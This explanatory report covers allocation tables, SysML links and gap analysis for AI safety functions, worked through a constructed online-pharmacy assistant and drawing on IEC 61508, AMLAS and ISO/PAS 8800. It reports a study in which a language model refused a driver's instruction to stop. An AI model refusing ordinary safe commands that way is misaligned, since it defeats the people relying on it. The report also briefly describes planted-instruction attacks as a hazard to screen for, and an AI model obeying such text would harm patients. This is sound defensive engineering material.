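# Allocation Tables and Gap Analysis for AI Safety Functions

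## Safety functions and the parties behind a deployed AI system

An allocation table records which part of a system performs each function or meets each requirement. Systems engineers draw up the table while designing a system and update it as the system changes. Gap analysis is the systematic search for safety functions that have no owner, or whose owner does not know about them or lacks the means to perform them. Both tasks are harder when the system contains an AI model, because different organisations often train the model, host it, build a product on it and offer that product to the public. Anyone filling in an allocation table first needs to know what counts as a safety function and who could perform one.

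### Hazards, safe states and safety functions

The vocabulary comes from functional safety, a branch of engineering whose main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade. A hazardous event is an event in which the hazard can cause harm, such as a hand reaching the blade. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm, such as the blade being at rest. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) describes a safety function as "what has to be done" to prevent a specified hazardous event or limit its consequences.

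*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. Analysts first ask what has to happen for the operator to stay unhurt. They might find that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within one second. Then they ask how dependable this safety function has to be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often somebody lifts the cover. They express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how likely the function is to work when needed. The function in this example is assigned SIL 2.

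The function is to stop the blade before a hand can reach it. The requirement, "within one second of the cover rising 5 millimetres, at SIL 2", states how well and under what conditions something must perform the function, precisely enough to test. The components are the identifiable parts that perform it: the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors that break the circuit, the motor and the brake. Functions and components do not correspond one to one. Five components perform a single function here, and a different design, such as a cover that stays locked until the blade is still, could perform the same function with other parts.

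Each safety integrity level (SIL) stands for a range of risk reduction. SIL 1 covers factors above 10 and up to 100, and SIL 2 covers factors above 100 and up to 1,000. If a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection, a safety function with a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. These figures assume that engineers can estimate how often a function fails. The IEC concedes that for complex programmable electronics, nobody can in practice determine every failure mode or test every behaviour. Doing so is even harder for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

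A project can also go wrong before building begins, because the specification omits a function the system needs. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 control system incidents, which traced 44% of the failures to the specification and another 20% to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to AI products. Both causes still apply, because an AI product also starts from a specification and its supplier may replace the underlying model while people are using it.

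Safety functions need not be electronic. IEC counts the critical actions of a human operator as part of a safety-related system, and its examples of such systems include a decision-support tool whose wrong results affect safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, defines functional safety more narrowly, as what active electronic safety systems achieve in hazardous situations, and places alarm responses, evacuation plans and role assignments under "organizational safety". The wider usage suits AI better because people do so much of the protective work. Under that usage, a safety function is something that a system or its people must do to prevent a specific hazardous event or limit its harm.

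The older concept also does not cover some of the risks of deploying AI. The 2004 guide defines safety by physical injury and damage to health, and it explains that the standard leaves out precautions against unauthorised persons. An AI deployment also has to deal with leaks of private data and with people who try to manipulate the model. The standard is under revision, and a draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association expects the finished edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

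### The pharmacy assistant and its twelve functions

In a constructed example, an online pharmacy deploys an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about their medicines and prepare orders for the refills they request. A software vendor built the assistant on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of text. Another company trained the model, and the vendor accesses it through a cloud platform. The assistant can look up patient records and the leaflets that come in medicine boxes, and it needs twelve safety functions.

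| | Safety function (constructed example) | Hazardous event that it prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Refuse dangerous dosing advice | A patient takes a harmful dose on the assistant's advice |
| F2 | Screen incoming text for planted instructions | Text hidden in a message or document turns the assistant to someone else's purpose |
| F3 | Screen answers | A dangerous answer reaches the patient's screen |
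| F4 | Restrict access to patient records | The assistant discloses one patient's record to another |
| F5 | Require a pharmacist's approval of orders | The pharmacy sends out the wrong medicine or quantity |
| F6 | Pass emergencies to a human | A patient with signs of an overdose goes on typing to a machine |
| F7 | Record actions | Harm recurs because nobody can reconstruct what the assistant did |
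| F8 | Watch the records for harm | A pattern of bad advice continues unnoticed |
| F9 | Stop the assistant | A fault that staff already know about goes on hurting patients |
| F10 | Re-test after a model update | A new model version brings a danger that the old one did not have |
| F11 | Report serious incidents | Others who could fix the fault, or who run the same product, get no warning |
| F12 | Check advice against the leaflet | Advice contradicts the approved information for the medicine |

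F5 again shows how a function, a requirement and a component differ. The function is to require a pharmacist's approval. A requirement might be, "The order system releases a refill only after a named pharmacist has approved it." The components could be the order database, an approval screen and a staffed desk.

F1, F3 and F12 deliberately overlap in guarding against a harmful dose. In the current edition of the standard, IEC (2010) observes that safety in most situations comes from several systems that rely on many technologies, and that a safety strategy has to consider the whole combination. The pharmacy could also remove some hazards. For example, F4 would not be needed if the assistant had no access to patient records. IEC calls such inherently safe design "of primary importance".

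The safe state is less obvious here than with a blade. It means keeping a doubtful order in the queue and withholding a dangerous answer from the patient. But a patient who has just described an overdose is in more danger if the screen goes blank, so the safe state in that case is to connect the patient to a person. F9 therefore protects patients only if someone is ready to take over their questions when the assistant stops.

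### Five parties, and what each can see and change

Five parties could perform these functions. The table describes their usual positions; contracts and product settings can widen or narrow them.

| Party | In the constructed example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider: trains and supplies the model | The company that trained the language model | Training data, its own test results, known failure modes | The model itself, including what it has learned to refuse, and when a new version comes out |
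| Platform provider: hosts the model and supplies computing, access control and logs | The cloud company | Which accounts call the model, and whatever its logs hold | Hosting, access rights, log settings |
| Application developer: builds a product on the model | The software vendor | Its own code, the instructions it gives the model, tests of the assembled product | Instructions, filters, connected tools, choice of model |
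| Deployer: puts the product to use under its own authority | The pharmacy | Patients, orders, complaints, actual errors | Staffing, procedures, who may use the assistant, whether it runs at all |
| User: uses the deployed product | The patient | Their own symptoms and medicines, the answers on the screen | What they type, and whether they follow the advice |

Different parties in this chain often hold knowledge of the model and knowledge of its use. Makers of a task-specific system usually know its final use, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), whereas makers of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of the uses that customers will find. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that businesses deploying AI understand their own use best but may not know about limitations and failure modes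 that a supplier has already found.

Part of the reason is commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several suppliers' products are used together. In the pharmacy, the model might abbreviate "micrograms" in a way that the vendor's answer filter does not recognise. The model provider's tests and the vendor's tests could both pass, and the error would first appear in front of a patient.

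People disagree about whether the developers or the operators of an AI system should answer for its results. NTIA, a US government agency, weighed public comments on this question in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). Some commenters favoured holding developers accountable, because they make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of their models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on operators, who in its view make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable, and that developers should tell operators the intended uses while operators report actual effects back. The pharmacy example supports this, because the pharmacy's staff will be the first to hear of a bad answer, but only the model provider can retrain the model that produced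 it.

The names of the parties are not standard, which causes confusion. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the intermediary who adapts a model, which this report calls the application developer, and "user" for the business that the European Union's AI Act calls a deployer. Two companies can therefore agree that "the deployer" will handle a task and each believe that the other has taken it on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* uses the terms "model providers" and "orchestrated service providers", the latter supplying platforms that integrate and govern models. An industry framework, CoSAI's *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), separates the model provider from those who serve the model and those who run the platform, and lists data providers as a separate role. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, did not separate platform providers from application developers until the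 May 2026 version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

The chain can include more than five parties. If the assistant takes its leaflets from an outside database, F12 depends on whoever maintains that database. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider such tool suppliers perhaps the hardest case, because their tools can be central to what an AI agent does, yet they fall outside the AI Act's core categories. The assistant can also affect people who take no part in the chain, such as a child whose parent asks it about a dose.

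### Responsible, accountable, liable, to blame

For any one function, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for whether it was done. They may be the same person but often aren't. IMDA describes how the consultancy PwC Singapore divides the work around an AI system that drafts reports. An internal engineering team builds and monitors the guardrails, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure human oversight is in place. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist on shift is responsible for reviewing an order under F5. A manager might be accountable for whether those reviews happen, including on a night when two pharmacists are ill.

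"Responsible" has other meanings outside such work plans. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four of them, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose the vendor in the constructed example switches off the answer filter to speed up replies. The assistant then tells a patient to take double the safe dose, and the patient falls ill.

*Role-responsibility* consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a role. Keeping the filter on was the vendor's task. Porter and colleagues propose that such an assignment should be clear, appropriate to the context, achievable with the actor's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. If the vendor's engineers also had orders to cut response times whatever the consequences, the assignment failed the last criterion before the patient used the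 system.

*Causal responsibility* requires only that an actor was a cause of the outcome, not necessarily the main one. Under the suggested test, an actor is a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The model's wrong answer, the missing filter and the patient's decision to follow the advice form such a set, so the model, the vendor and the patient are all causally responsible.

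*Legal liability* has further requirements. In common-law countries, an actor is liable for negligence only if it owed the injured person a duty of care, its breach of that duty caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge.

*Moral responsibility* comes in two degrees. An outcome is attributable to those who caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They are also morally accountable, meaning that they deserve blame, if they failed in a moral duty or took less care than others could expect of them. "Accountable" has a different meaning in a work plan, where the accountable manager may have done everything right.

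Causal responsibility is necessary but never sufficient for liability and for moral attributability. The patient, for example, helped to cause the illness but is hardly to blame for it. The AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but on this account it cannot hold duties, be liable or deserve blame, so any inquiry must extend to people and institutions. An allocation table deals with role-responsibility, the only sense of responsibility that the parties can settle among themselves before anything goes wrong.

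They can also settle it badly. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver alone carried criminal liability. The driver had been negligent, but investigators had also documented engineering failures. The pharmacist who approves orders under F5 could be blamed in a similar way, as the last person to handle an order that several companies' products had shaped.

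All of this reflects what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands": when many contributors produce an outcome, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe control and knowledge in AI as fragmented along with responsibility, so that no participant has a complete view of the risks. Downstream companies may have formal duties but lack the technical means to monitor or override what the AI does. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a trained model combines the work of its many contributors in a single artefact. An ambiguous clause in the guidelines for the people who rated the model's answers can become a flaw in every product built on it, and that flaw will reach patients unless a downstream safety function, such as F3 or F12, catches it.

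## Functional, structural and requirement allocation tables

The pharmacy's assistant has twelve safety functions. Systems engineers use three kinds of table to record which parts of a system perform such functions. A functional allocation table maps functions to the components that perform them. A structural allocation table maps the parts of an abstract design to the concrete parts that implement them. A requirement allocation table maps each requirement to the component that must satisfy it and the test that verifies it.

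Engineers allocated requirements long before they had a standard notation for it. The systems engineering handbooks of NASA and the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society, teach engineers to divide a system's requirements among its subsystems, and then among each subsystem's components. In March 2003 INCOSE and the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, jointly requested an extension of UML, a software design notation, for systems engineering. The result was the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), and OMG's *What is SysML?* dates the release of version 1.0 to September 2007. Engineers use SysML to describe a system as a set of linked elements, including its parts, what they do, what flows between them and which requirements they must meet. This description is the design model, which is different from an AI model.

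### One link, one row

The SysML 1.4 specification (OMG, 2015) defines allocation as the mapping of elements across the structures or hierarchies of a design model. The basic unit is a link labeled "allocate". Its "from" end is the element being allocated, such as a function, and its "to" end is the element that receives it, such as a component. Each link has exactly one element at each end, so a function that two components share needs two links. The link appears as a dashed arrow on a diagram and as a row in a table, which gives the kind and name of the element at each end.

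OMG's worked example is a hybrid sport utility vehicle accelerating on power from a combustion engine and an electric motor. It contains five links:

| From | To | What the link records |
|---|---|---|
| ProportionPower | PowerControlUnit | The control unit divides the work between the two power sources |
| ProvideGasPower | Internal Combustion Engine | The engine supplies power from fuel |
| ControlElectricPower | ElectricalPowerController | The controller regulates the electric power |
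| ProvideElectricPower | Electrical Motor Generator | The motor supplies power from electricity |
| driveCurrent | ElectricCurrent | The current in the description of functions is the current that runs between the parts |

OMG prints these links as a sparse matrix, with the five sources down the side and the five targets across the top. Five of the 25 cells contain the word "allocate" and the rest are empty. The filled cells run down the diagonal because each source has one target and each target has one source.

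Both forms hold the same links, but a matrix is better for finding gaps, provided that someone has entered the function. If an engineer forgets to allocate ProvideElectricPower, the list is one row shorter and still looks complete, while the matrix shows an empty row for that function. Teams should also check what their software prints, because table formats tend to vary by vendor, according to PivotPoint Technology's *What is an Allocation Table and how is it used?*

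### From functions to components

Four of the vehicle's five links are behaviour allocations, which connect something the system does to the part that does it. Behaviour allocation requires engineers to describe function and form separately and then map one to the other. OMG concedes that this separation does not fit object-oriented programming, in which a unit of software holds both its data and its behaviour. It defends the separation by citing experience with large, complex systems but gives no examples.

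For safety functions, a further reason is that a team that starts from hazardous events, as the pharmacy did, can discover a function that no component performs. If the team starts by listing what each component does, every function on the list will already have a component.

In the constructed example, the assistant has eight components. The model writes the answers, and the model provider's safety filter checks text entering and leaving the model. Every call to the model passes through the cloud gateway, which keeps logs. The vendor's application code runs the chat and includes a second filter for answers. The pharmacy has a records database, an order system, a monitoring dashboard and a desk where a pharmacist sits. Each × in the matrix stands for one "allocate" link.

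| Function (constructed example) | Model | Provider's safety filter | Cloud gateway with logs | Application code | Records database | Order system | Monitoring dashboard | Pharmacist's desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Refuse dangerous dosing advice | × | | | | | | | |
| F2 Screen incoming text | | × | | | | | | |
| F3 Screen answers | | × | | × | | | | |
| F4 Restrict access to records | | | | × | × | | | |
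| F5 Require approval of orders | | | | | | × | | × |
| F6 Pass emergencies to a human | × | | | × | | | | × |
| F7 Record actions | | | × | | | | | |
| F8 Watch the records for harm | | | | | | | × | |
| F9 Stop the assistant | | | × | × | | | | |
| F10 Re-test after a model update | | | | | | | | |
| F11 Report serious incidents | | | | | | | | |
| F12 Check advice against the leaflet | | | | | | | | |

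Five functions have more than one component, and the marks do not show whether a function needs all of its components or whether some are backups. F6 fails if any of its components fails, because the model has to recognise the signs of an overdose, the application code has to transfer the conversation and the pharmacist has to answer it. For F3, the provider's filter and the vendor's filter both check the same answer, and either could stop a dangerous one alone.

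F10, F11 and F12 have no component. Re-testing after a model update is a process in which engineers choose and run tests, read the results and decide whether patients may use the new version. A person has to report an incident, though the dashboard can supply the evidence. The gap for F12 is less obvious because the assistant can look up leaflets, but no component compares the finished answer with a leaflet, and the pharmacist's desk receives orders and emergencies, not ordinary answers. The design leaves patients to make the comparison themselves, using the leaflet in the medicine box.

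The team could fill part of these rows by changing the design. The vendor could write code that compares any dose in an answer with the leaflet, which would give F12 a component. The platform provider could set the gateway to refuse unapproved model versions. This would give F10 a component for blocking untested versions, but people would still have to do the testing.

The team could also mark F11 in the column for the pharmacist's desk. SysML allows functions to be allocated to human work. An IBM manual, *Model Driven Systems Development with Rational Products*, allocates greeting restaurant guests jointly to software and a human greeter. But if nobody at the pharmacist's desk has the task of reporting incidents, the mark is worse than a blank because it hides the gap from anyone who reads the matrix.

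### From abstract parts to concrete parts

A structural allocation table links two descriptions of the system's parts. Engineers often start with an abstract, or "logical", design that shows what kinds of part the system needs, and work out the concrete, or "physical", design later. OMG declines to define "logical" and "physical" and says only that engineers need to record the links between separate representations. In car electronics, for example, engineers decide which control unit runs each piece of software. Ansys' engineering tool documentation, *Allocation and Traceability*, lists this as one use of allocation.

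Keeping the two designs apart makes it easier to compare alternatives. O'Reilly's *Modeling Allocation between Independent Structural Hierarchies*, a section of the textbook *A Practical Guide to SysML*, points out that engineers can evaluate several physical allocations of one logical design in a trade study, which weighs options against each other. The pharmacy could keep its abstract design and ask what would change if the model ran on the vendor's own servers. Its present structural table has one row per link:

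| Kind | From: abstract design (constructed example) | To: concrete part |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Answer writer | Model |
| Part | Text checker | Provider's safety filter |
| Part | Text checker | Application code |
| Part | Conversation manager | Application code |
| Connector | Line between conversation manager and answer writer | Cloud gateway with logs |
| Part | Activity history | Cloud gateway with logs |
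| Part | Patient file | Records database |
| Part | Order queue | Order system |
| Part | Overview for staff | Monitoring dashboard |
| Part | Human backup | Pharmacist's desk |

The fifth row records a connector that becomes a part, which OMG gives as a typical need when engineers add detail to a design. On the abstract drawing, a line joins the conversation manager to the answer writer. In the real system, that line is a gateway run by a separate company, with access rights, settings and outages. A team that looked for hazards only in the boxes of its abstract drawing would miss the gateway. Another difficulty is that the text checker, a single box in the abstract design, maps to components from two companies, neither of which built the whole checker.

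Allocation also applies to things that move through the system. Flow allocation links a flow in the description of functions to a flow or connection in the description of parts, as with driveCurrent in the vehicle. O'Reilly's *Allocation*, from the book *Systems Engineering with SysML/UML*, explains that an explicit link is useful because a complete design model normally contains the connection only deep in its details, and engineers want to record it early in a project. In the pharmacy, the patient's question is one flow in the description of functions. In the description of parts, it passes from the application code through the gateway and the provider's filter to the model, and a copy stays in the logs. That copy is personal health information, so the flow bears on F4 as well as F7.

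Version 1.4 deals mainly with flows of objects, such as current or data. It has no specific allocation for control flow, in which the end of one step triggers the next, although engineers can represent it with another UML relationship. For F6, the trigger matters most because even if the model correctly recognises an overdose, the patient gets no help unless this triggers the transfer to a person.

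### Requirements use other links

Engineers speak of allocating requirements, but SysML does not use the "allocate" link for this, as O'Reilly's *Types of Allocation*, also from *A Practical Guide to SysML*, explains. It provides a set of links with narrower meanings:

- A *derive* link connects a requirement to the broader one from which it follows. OMG's example is a requirement for a vehicle's acceleration, from which analysts derive requirements for engine power, vehicle weight and body drag.
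- A *satisfy* link connects a requirement to the part of the design that should fulfil it. The engine design satisfies the requirement for engine power.
- A *verify* link connects a requirement to a test case or another means of finding out whether the system fulfils it. The verdict can be pass, fail, inconclusive or error.

OMG applies these links to a US federal rule on car brakes. The rule requires a separate reservoir compartment for each brake subsystem, so that a leak from one does not drain another completely. OMG derives two requirements from it, one for separate compartments and another to prevent a complete loss of fluid. It links these to the master cylinder and the two brake lines that should satisfy them, and attaches a rationale to each choice. A verify link connects a separate requirement, on breaking in the brakes, to a test in which the car accelerates and brakes 200 times.

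SysML also has a generic *trace* link. OMG calls its meaning "quite weak" and recommends against combining it with the other links, since it shows only that two things are related. Ansys' documentation uses "traces" for all links between a SysML design and safety requirements. A team using such a tool should check whether its traces distinguish a component that should satisfy a requirement from a test that verifies it.

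OMG names inspection, analysis, demonstration and test as the standard verification methods. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also uses *verify* links, and *Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (2026) adds review of design as a fifth method. In JPL's scheme, a requirement has a "Verified By" link to an activity. Information from the activity flows back to the requirement, so an engineer who opens the requirement can see its verification status.

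OMG's requirements table can have columns for the requirement's text, the elements that satisfy it, its links to other elements and the rationale. The pharmacy's version keeps the columns most useful for finding gaps:

| | Requirement (constructed example) | Satisfied by | Verified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model does not recommend a dose above the leaflet's maximum | Model | Test with questions that invite an excessive dose |
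| R2 | The filter blocks text that contains planted instructions | Provider's safety filter | Test with doctored messages and documents |
| R3 | No answer with a dose above the leaflet's maximum reaches the screen | Provider's safety filter, application code | Test with dangerous answers fed to the filters |
| R4 | A patient who is signed in can open only their own record | Application code, records database | Test with requests for another patient's record |
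| R5a | The order system releases a refill only after a named pharmacist has approved it | Order system | Test with an unapproved order |
| R5b | The pharmacist compares each order with the patient's record before approving it | Pharmacist's desk | Inspection of a sample of approved orders |
| R6 | A patient who describes signs of an overdose reaches a person | Model, application code, pharmacist's desk | Demonstration with staged conversations, including at night |
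| R7 | The logs hold every question, answer and order request | Cloud gateway with logs | Inspection of the logs after a staged session |
| R8 | The dashboard shows each complaint beside the conversation that led to it | Monitoring dashboard | Demonstration with staged complaints |
| R9 | After a stop command, no patient receives an answer from the model | Cloud gateway with logs, application code | Test during a staged conversation |
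| R10 | No new model version answers patients before it has passed the tests for R1 to R9 | None | Inspection of test dates and release dates |
| R11 | The vendor and the model provider hear of every serious incident | None | Inspection of incident files and letters |
| R12 | Someone compares dosing advice with the leaflet before the patient acts on it | None | None |

F5 has two requirements because the order system and the pharmacist can fail in different ways. The software might always require approval while a tired pharmacist approves everything. Under OMG's default rule, a compound requirement holds only if all of its parts hold, so passing a test of R5a alone does not show that the pharmacy fulfils F5.

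R10 and R11 can be verified even though no component satisfies them. An auditor could check whether the work was done by comparing the date of each model version with the date of its tests. R12 has neither a component nor a check, because the pharmacy cannot observe what patients do with a leaflet at home. No row gives a maximum failure rate for a component, though one will be needed for a model that can answer the same question differently each time.

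The "satisfied by" column names the design elements "intended to satisfy" the requirement, which is how OMG describes a satisfy link. The last column provides evidence of whether they do, once somebody has carried out the check and recorded a verdict.

### What SysML version 2 changes

OMG rebuilt SysML for version 2. OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) announced its adoption in July 2025, and OMG (2025) lists the formal specification under September. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a draft based on version 2 that is intended to replace its 2017 SysML standard.

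The definition of allocation is stronger in version 2 than in version 1.4, where allocation only associated elements with one another. In the February 2024 beta, OMG (2024) writes that the target "is responsible for realizing some or all of the intent" of the source. No Magic, which makes modelling software, defines allocation almost identically in its version 2 documentation. The new definition makes the arrow's purpose clear, but "some or all" does not specify how much of a function the target is responsible for.

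Nested allocations can settle that. An allocation still has exactly two ends, but it can contain smaller allocations that break it down. The pharmacy could allocate F6 to the assistant's service as a whole, then use smaller allocations inside that one to make the model responsible for recognising an emergency, the application code for transferring the conversation and the pharmacist's desk for answering the patient. This would show that F6 needs all three, which the matrix cannot show.

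The notation for nesting has caused confusion, however. In *Representative notation example for allocation confusing/wrong?*, Gery (2024) told OMG that the specification's example was "for sure confusing" and questioned whether its text was correct. The issue was still open in September 2025.

Teams can also define their own kinds of allocation and restrict which types of element are allowed at each end. According to No Magic, the elements in a link must conform to the types set in its definition. A pharmacy team could define a "safety allocation" that runs only from a safety function to a component, and the software could then reject a link drawn backwards. In version 1.4, teams could already create subtypes of the link and were told to add suitable constraints.

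Version 2 also lets an engineer connect a function to a part by stating, in the part's description, that the part performs an action. Discussing one of OMG's code examples in *Allocation*, the training company Webel argues that such "performed actions" are the natural way to give functions to abstract parts, and that allocation should then map the abstract parts to the physical ones. The same action then appears under both the abstract part and the physical one, and Webel suggests extra labels to tell them apart. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (2025), a collection of 161 design models for testing software that writes SysML, takes its categories from the official version 2 training material, and these still include functional allocation.

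A search for gaps in a version 2 design has to cover both "allocate" links and statements that a part performs a function. A search for "allocate" links alone might miss such a statement and report that the function has no component.

### What an allocation link does not establish

An "allocate" link does not show that anyone has built anything. OMG expects it to be a "precursor to a more concrete relationship" and says that engineers often associate elements in preliminary and sometimes tentative ways. The version 2 beta retains the wording about early use. *A Practical Guide to SysML*, in its chapter on allocations, likewise calls allocation a prelude to more rigorous relationships that engineers establish as they refine the design. If the pharmacy draws a link from F2 to the provider's safety filter at the first design meeting and never revisits it, the link will look the same on launch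 day as one that the team has confirmed with tests.

The link also does not show that the target can do the work. Version 1.4 permits it between any two named elements, so an engineer could allocate F9 to the leaflet database without breaking the basic rules. People who know the component have to judge whether it has the information, access and time it needs.

In an activity diagram, which shows the steps of a process, an engineer can draw a lane for each component and place each step in the lane of the component that is to perform it. Each placement counts as an "allocate" link, but OMG also states that it does not give the component "any direct responsibility for invoking behavior" in its lane. An engineer who wants to express that responsibility has to use UML's ordinary lanes. If the pharmacy's engineers put "stop the assistant" in the gateway's lane, the diagram shows where the stop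 takes effect but not who or what gives the command. A gateway that waits for a command will let a faulty assistant keep running until one arrives.

SysML version 2 uses the word "responsible", but its links can target a bolt or a database, so the word does not imply that somebody has accepted a duty. SysML also allows organisations as targets. Version 1.4 accepts any named element, and in the version 2 beta OMG lists organisations, facilities and users among the things a part can represent, but neither version requires their inclusion. In the pharmacy's matrix, F8 is marked under the monitoring dashboard, and that row would be complete under SysML's rules even if no company had told an employee to look at the screen.

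## Safety functions shared between a learned model and its safeguards

In the pharmacy's functional allocation table, F1 (refuse dangerous dosing advice) is marked only under the model. The model writes the refusals, but whether it refuses depends on two companies. The model provider trained it to recognise dangerous requests. The vendor gives it a system prompt, which is a set of plain-language instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The vendor's application code also selects which leaflet text and earlier messages reach the model, and filters then check the answer.

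Suppose a patient asks whether to take a missed tablet together with the next one, which is harmless with some medicines and dangerous with others. If the application code fetches the leaflet of a similarly named medicine, an unchanged model may give harmful advice even though its training and system prompt are sound. If the vendor adds "always give a direct answer" to the system prompt after complaints about evasive replies, the unchanged model might answer questions that it refused the day before.

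### Why engineers cannot inspect the model for one function

A language model has no separate part for refusing to give dangerous advice that an engineer could remove and examine like the interlock on a machine. The numerical values that produce a refusal also produce everything else the model writes. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that, with most machine learning, engineers cannot use inspection or formal methods to find out whether a model meets its safety requirements. Engineers have to rely on tests and on safeguards around the model.

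A change made for one purpose can affect another. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, cite a 2023 finding that further training on harmless-looking data, such as mathematical symbols, had unintended consequences. They also connected four language models in turn to Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands, and gave each model the same 30 spoken commands. One model refused an instruction to stop. A provider's refusal training, designed for general use, can disable a safety function in a car.

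Companies that build on someone else's model have little access to its internals, so many of their guardrails are plain-text instructions to the model. Feakins and colleagues report some initial success with this approach, but also quote a comparison to "a fox guarding the henhouse". In the pharmacy, a system prompt that forbids dosing advice above the leaflet's maximum works only if the model follows it.

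### AMLAS: from system requirements to model requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the methods safety engineers have for giving requirements to components that learn from data. AMLAS comes from the University of York.

AMLAS starts with the safety requirements of the whole system. Engineers allocate some of these to the learned component, based on descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role. The allocated requirements do not mention machine learning at this stage, so they would be the same for any technology. The allocation has to reflect other safeguards. If a component that does not use machine learning provides a backup, the learned component may be responsible for less of the system's safety. A human who can step in is also a safeguard, but engineers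 have to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Engineers then translate each allocated requirement into requirements they can measure on the model. These must cover performance, such as how often the model is right, and robustness to inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. Engineers could ask how many signs a careful human driver misses in 1,000 miles and how many signs the car will pass in that distance. This gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the detector does not have to succeed on every frame. The example ends with three requirements for the detector:

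- It finds a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

For the model itself, Paterson and colleagues replace these with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The model must keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. Engineers must also show that 0.90 is high enough to meet the three original requirements. Later stages of AMLAS cover training data, training, testing and installation. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component.

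All of this assumes a bounded task. A stop sign is either present or absent, a person can label each picture correctly, and experts can list the relevant weather conditions. AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on traditional machine learning, not large language models. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the requirements they write down. They think it is very hard to formalise a credible set of concrete safety requirements in an open setting.

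The pharmacy could still use much of the method. Pharmacists can label answers to a thousand dosing questions as safe or harmful, which is enough for a performance requirement. Robustness is harder because the equivalent of the weather list has no obvious end. It would have to include misspelt medicines, unfamiliar units, several languages and a patient who mentions a second medicine only at the end of a long conversation.

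### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for AI in road vehicles

Carmakers have a more formal document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The guidance covers every use of AI to which engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements, whether the AI performs the function itself or acts as a safety mechanism. In the pharmacy, the model performs the function, and an answer filter built on another language model would be a safety mechanism.

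ISO/PAS 8800 centres on an assurance argument for each project, a structured, evidence-based case that the AI is safe enough. Carmakers derive safety requirements for the AI, control the quality of its data, test it, analyse its errors and re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are on the road. ISO considers AI applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed requirements that would guarantee acceptably low risk. If the AI cannot meet a requirement, engineers return to the design of the surrounding system. They can restrict the operating conditions or add redundancy, as Skoglund and colleagues explain.

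ISO/PAS 8800 also requires much of the work to be done beforehand, including hazard analysis, which is outside its scope. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's overall risk target into performance requirements and assigned them to the AI component. It argues that this has not been done for level 3 cars, which drive themselves under some conditions. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the recommended inputs for deriving requirements also include "input space definitions". Nobody can give a range for what patients will type as engineers can for the voltages and temperatures that a battery sensor will report.

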